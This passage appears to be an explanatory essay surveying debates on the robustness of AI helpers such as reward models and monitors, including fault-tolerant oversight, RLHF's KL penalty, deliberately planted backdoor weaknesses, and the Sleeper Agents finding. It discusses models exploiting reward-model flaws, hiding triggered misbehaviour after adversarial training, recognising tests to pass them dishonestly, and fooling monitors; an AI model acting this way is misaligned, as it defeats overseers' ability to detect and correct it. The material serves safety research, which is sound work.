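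On CIFAR-10, training for robustness now reduces ordinary accuracy much less than it once did, but the best robust models still misclassify about a quarter of attacked images. A small loss of ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't mean the protection is good enough.

The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers solve the problem before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. The standard for "solved" is fairly low. Attackers must have no practical way to cause a catastrophe, but they may still win small advantages, such as 10% more resources in a trade. These odds imply an 80% chance that developers will have to build the first transformative systems with vulnerable helpers.

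One reason to expect a solution later is that much more money would depend on it, and AI could do some of the research. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent. People broke ciphers for centuries, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense scrutiny.

The essay also called for studies of whether robustness improves faster or slower than ordinary ability as models grow. Gleave later helped conduct one, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, and its results give reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

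### Oversight that tolerates fooled helpers

Gleave and McLean are more hopeful about designing oversight that still works when a helper is fooled, which they call fault-tolerant alignment. Computer security uses a similar approach when it limits what each program may do, so that a flaw in one causes less damage. They suggest several measures:

- Keep the main system from querying its auditing tools, and keep the audit results out of its training.
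- Use several helpers that work in different ways, so that one may raise the alarm when another is fooled. Similar helpers add less protection because attacks often transfer between models.
- Periodically return the main system to an earlier version and train it again with the corrected helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same attack. If the retrained system behaves differently, the old one may have been exploiting a mistake.
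- Start with a system that imitates people and limit how far training can move it.

RLHF often uses the last measure. Let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score for an answer $y$, $\pi_0$ the starting model's probabilities for its answers, and $\pi$ the new model's. Training then aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily to penalise the move. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

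Suppose the starting model would give a certain nonsense answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above every other answer. With the penalty strength β at 2, the trained model gives that answer about 0.015% of the time. At 1 the rate is 2.2%, and at 0.5 it is 99.8%. A strong penalty makes the reward model's mistake nearly harmless, but it would hold back an equally rare, brilliant answer just as much. The method is therefore least useful where developers most want a system to outperform the people it learned from.

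### Whether people can correct the helper in time

A commenter on the essay argued that a reward model doesn't have to be right about every possible answer, only about those the main system currently gives. When the main system learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model, the bad answers turn up in the next batch that people rate. Those ratings correct the reward model, and training continues. On this view, a fragile reward model increases the number of human ratings developers need but doesn't make the finished system unsafe. The commenter added that RLHF already works well commercially and seems to need fewer ratings as models grow.

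Gleave accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF. If the corrections never caught up, the main system would move from one exploit to the next and be useless, but probably not very dangerous. He worried mainly that the number of corrections needed could be enormous. Suppose an exploit has 20 details that can each take two forms. Twenty corrections are enough if each teaches the reward model to ignore one detail, but it takes more than a million if each fixes only one exact combination. KataGo's defences, which kept failing against new variations of the same trick, suggest this worry is reasonable.

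He also doubted that present experience with RLHF would carry over to more capable systems. So far, RLHF has mostly brought out abilities that a language model already had. Teaching a system to do something better than any person would probably take much more training. The system would then have more opportunities to find exploits, and there would likely be too few new human ratings to correct them all.

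Gleave and the commenter also disagreed about whether exploits do lasting harm if people later correct them. Gleave thought that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, might produce a part of the system that works against its developers, and that later training might teach this part to hide. The commenter expected the effect to be mostly harmless. Gleave said that his concern about helpers didn't depend on this point.

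The commenter also pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains the main system on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected this would only make the problem less visible, because the method derives from the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty.

The argument from correction is weakest when people can't recognise a bad answer. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, host Daniel Filan imagines Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive. People would have to reward it for decisions that raise long-run profit, but they may not know which decisions those are. Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, replies that people could judge many such decisions reasonably well if they could look years ahead and nothing were optimising against their judgement. He thinks both conditions are missing for much of what people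 want from AI.

Gleave suggested that a helper might answer "I don't know" whenever a person couldn't judge, or when an input looked deceptive, and leave the case to a more elaborate form of oversight. That may be easier than getting every answer right. But it requires detecting deceptive inputs, and attackers have repeatedly evaded detectors designed for this.

### Avoiding inputs that mislead

In another online discussion, a participant argued that an AI system doesn't have to withstand every possible input to be safe, because people don't either. Clever enough manipulation could probably corrupt anyone's judgement, but most people don't go looking for it. If a genie offered a book written to be as convincing as possible, a sensible reader would distrust its conclusions. Chatbots can also be made to misbehave, but they don't seek out the prompts that cause this, so users who aren't trying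 to break them are mostly unaffected.

Others replied that an AI system which plans by searching for the action it rates highest is, in effect, searching for its own mistakes. One compared such a system to players in a role-playing game who discover that the rules let a few cheap ingredients make a huge explosion. Their search for a winning move ruins the game even though they mean its designer no harm. Another participant answered that the whole system does the planning, so a system that treats its judgement as unreliable in strange situations could steer its search away from them.

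This is a fairly good argument about a main system that chooses what to read and do. It applies much less to a reward model, which has to score whatever the main system produces, and it doesn't apply when an outsider chooses the input. People's own habits of avoidance are also imperfect. Gleave and McLean give the example of cult members who lost their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives.

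### Weaknesses left in on purpose

A weakness can also help the people overseeing a system. Another commenter on the essay suggested that testers could use deceptive prompts to make an AI reveal what it was hiding, for example that it had already broken into a server. Ideally, developers would make a system robust to most attacks but leave a few secret weaknesses. The commenter still thought that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

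Gleave agreed that weaknesses might be desirable in a main system, though not in a helper. Outsiders could exploit them too, but this matters less if the system runs on computers cut off from the outside world. Developers might also plant a weakness that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing how they made it. The system would behave normally unless an input contained the right secret, which would work like a password.

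*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposes that even a superintelligent system could have stable flaws in how it makes decisions, which an opponent could exploit by setting up the right situation. Casper draws possible flaws from well-known puzzles in decision theory and discusses how developers might implant them. Such a flaw could help developers control a system if it rarely affected ordinary decisions. But the paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show that developers could implant a flaw reliably or that the flaw would survive further training.

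Gleave also expected that transformative systems will eventually improve themselves until they are robust, if robustness is achievable in practice. There may therefore be only a short period in which a system is dangerous enough to need such tests but not yet capable enough to have fixed the weakness. The other commenter similarly argued that people would most need these exploits once AI systems could retrain themselves without permission. Even so, Gleave thought a test that works only for a while could give an early warning.

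### When a system recognises the test

Robust training might also make tests less informative if it teaches a system to recognise staged inputs. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to behave badly only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, then searched for other prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the models to behave well on those. The models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the test prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared, so the training made them look safer than they were.

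The experiment also supports Gleave's worry that correction can teach a system to hide bad behaviour. But the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. It also doesn't show that training a system to ignore altered pixels or planted instructions would help it recognise its developers' tests.

Gleave and McLean argue that a system which understands its situation and has long-term aims would expect automated checks and might try to pass them dishonestly. This would be hard if it didn't know which tests to expect and couldn't practise on them. That is another reason to keep audits separate from training, because each test used in training shows the system what a test looks like.

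### Robustness only where errors are catastrophic

A system may not have to resist every deceptive input if most of its mistakes do little harm. Gleave and McLean imagine a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 points for circling the block whenever someone has put certain stickers on the road signs, and −10 points for crashing. Someone with the right stickers could make the car drive in circles, which would be annoying but would not kill anyone, because the reward model still penalises crashes correctly. Gleave and McLean suggest that most of an AI system's small decisions are similarly low-stakes, but that its willingness to accept correction from people is high-stakes.

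Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this narrower goal in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. One language model suggested continuations of a story, and a classifier was meant to filter out any in which someone was injured. Paid workers looked for injuries the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. Afterwards, workers needed an average of 44 minutes to find a new failure, up from 20. With a tool that helped them search, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. The researchers could also make it very cautious without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories, probably because most stories can continue in many ways without an injury.

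This is encouraging evidence that robustness can come with little loss of ordinary accuracy when it covers one kind of error and the system has harmless alternatives. It is weaker evidence that catastrophes are preventable, since a determined attacker can work for far longer than 44 minutes. Gleave and McLean cite the study as evidence that language models remain exploitable after extensive adversarial training.

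How reliable a filter has to be also depends on how many times an attacker must get past it. In a discussion of AI and biological weapons, one proposal was to combine identity checks, human monitoring and a separate model for biology. One reply was that this plan still relies on automated monitors, so it is more expensive or less effective if they are easy to fool. If an attacker needed 30 dangerous answers and the monitor had an independent 50% chance of missing each request, all 30 would get through about once in a billion attempts. But an exploit that works every time would get all 30 requests past the monitor, even if the monitor rarely missed ordinary ones.

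### Who supplies the right answer

Adversarial training requires the right answer for every altered input. With images, researchers assume that a change within the perturbation budget leaves the label the same, which is usually true. There is no obvious equivalent for judging whether a plan is good, because changing one word or number can make a good plan terrible.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis argues that a system that judges actions correctly nearly all the time on ordinary inputs isn't safe to use as the target of an enormous search for better actions, because the search leads to inputs unlike any in the system's training. A commenter replied that adversarial training would need a model of which attacks are possible, and a superintelligent search could try almost anything. Developers could ask people to label the strange cases the search finds, but this would be slow and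 expensive, and people's own judgements of what is good might have weaknesses that the search could exploit.

Another commenter doubted that every category has boundaries suitable for robust training. Whether a business plan will be profitable, for instance, may depend on tiny details, so even a very small change to the plan could change the answer. Davis replied that some function from plans to profits still exists, and that failing to learn it accurately is a limitation of current tools. They can both be right, because a correct answer may exist for every plan even though developers can't obtain it by copying the answer for a similar plan, as they do with pictures.

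The essay also describes a 2018 disagreement about whether more computing power could make learned boundaries reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected that networks trained by gradient descent with any realistic amount of computing power would still have odd errors, or "squiggles", that a powerful intelligence could find. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought it more likely that classifying every altered picture correctly only takes a larger network and more data, and that adversarial training would then work.

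Davis tentatively sided with Christiano in 2024, because the attacks that Gaziv and colleagues made on robust models also changed what people saw. This suggests the models had learned boundaries closer to human ones. The gains from larger networks and more data on CIFAR-10 also partly support Christiano, but they cover only small changes to pictures, where the original label can usually be reused.

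The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues also points to a risk in using people to supply the labels. If a change to a picture makes people see a frog, "frog" may be a fair label. But if an AI system altered a plan until people approved of it, developers would need some other way to tell whether the plan had become better or only more persuasive.
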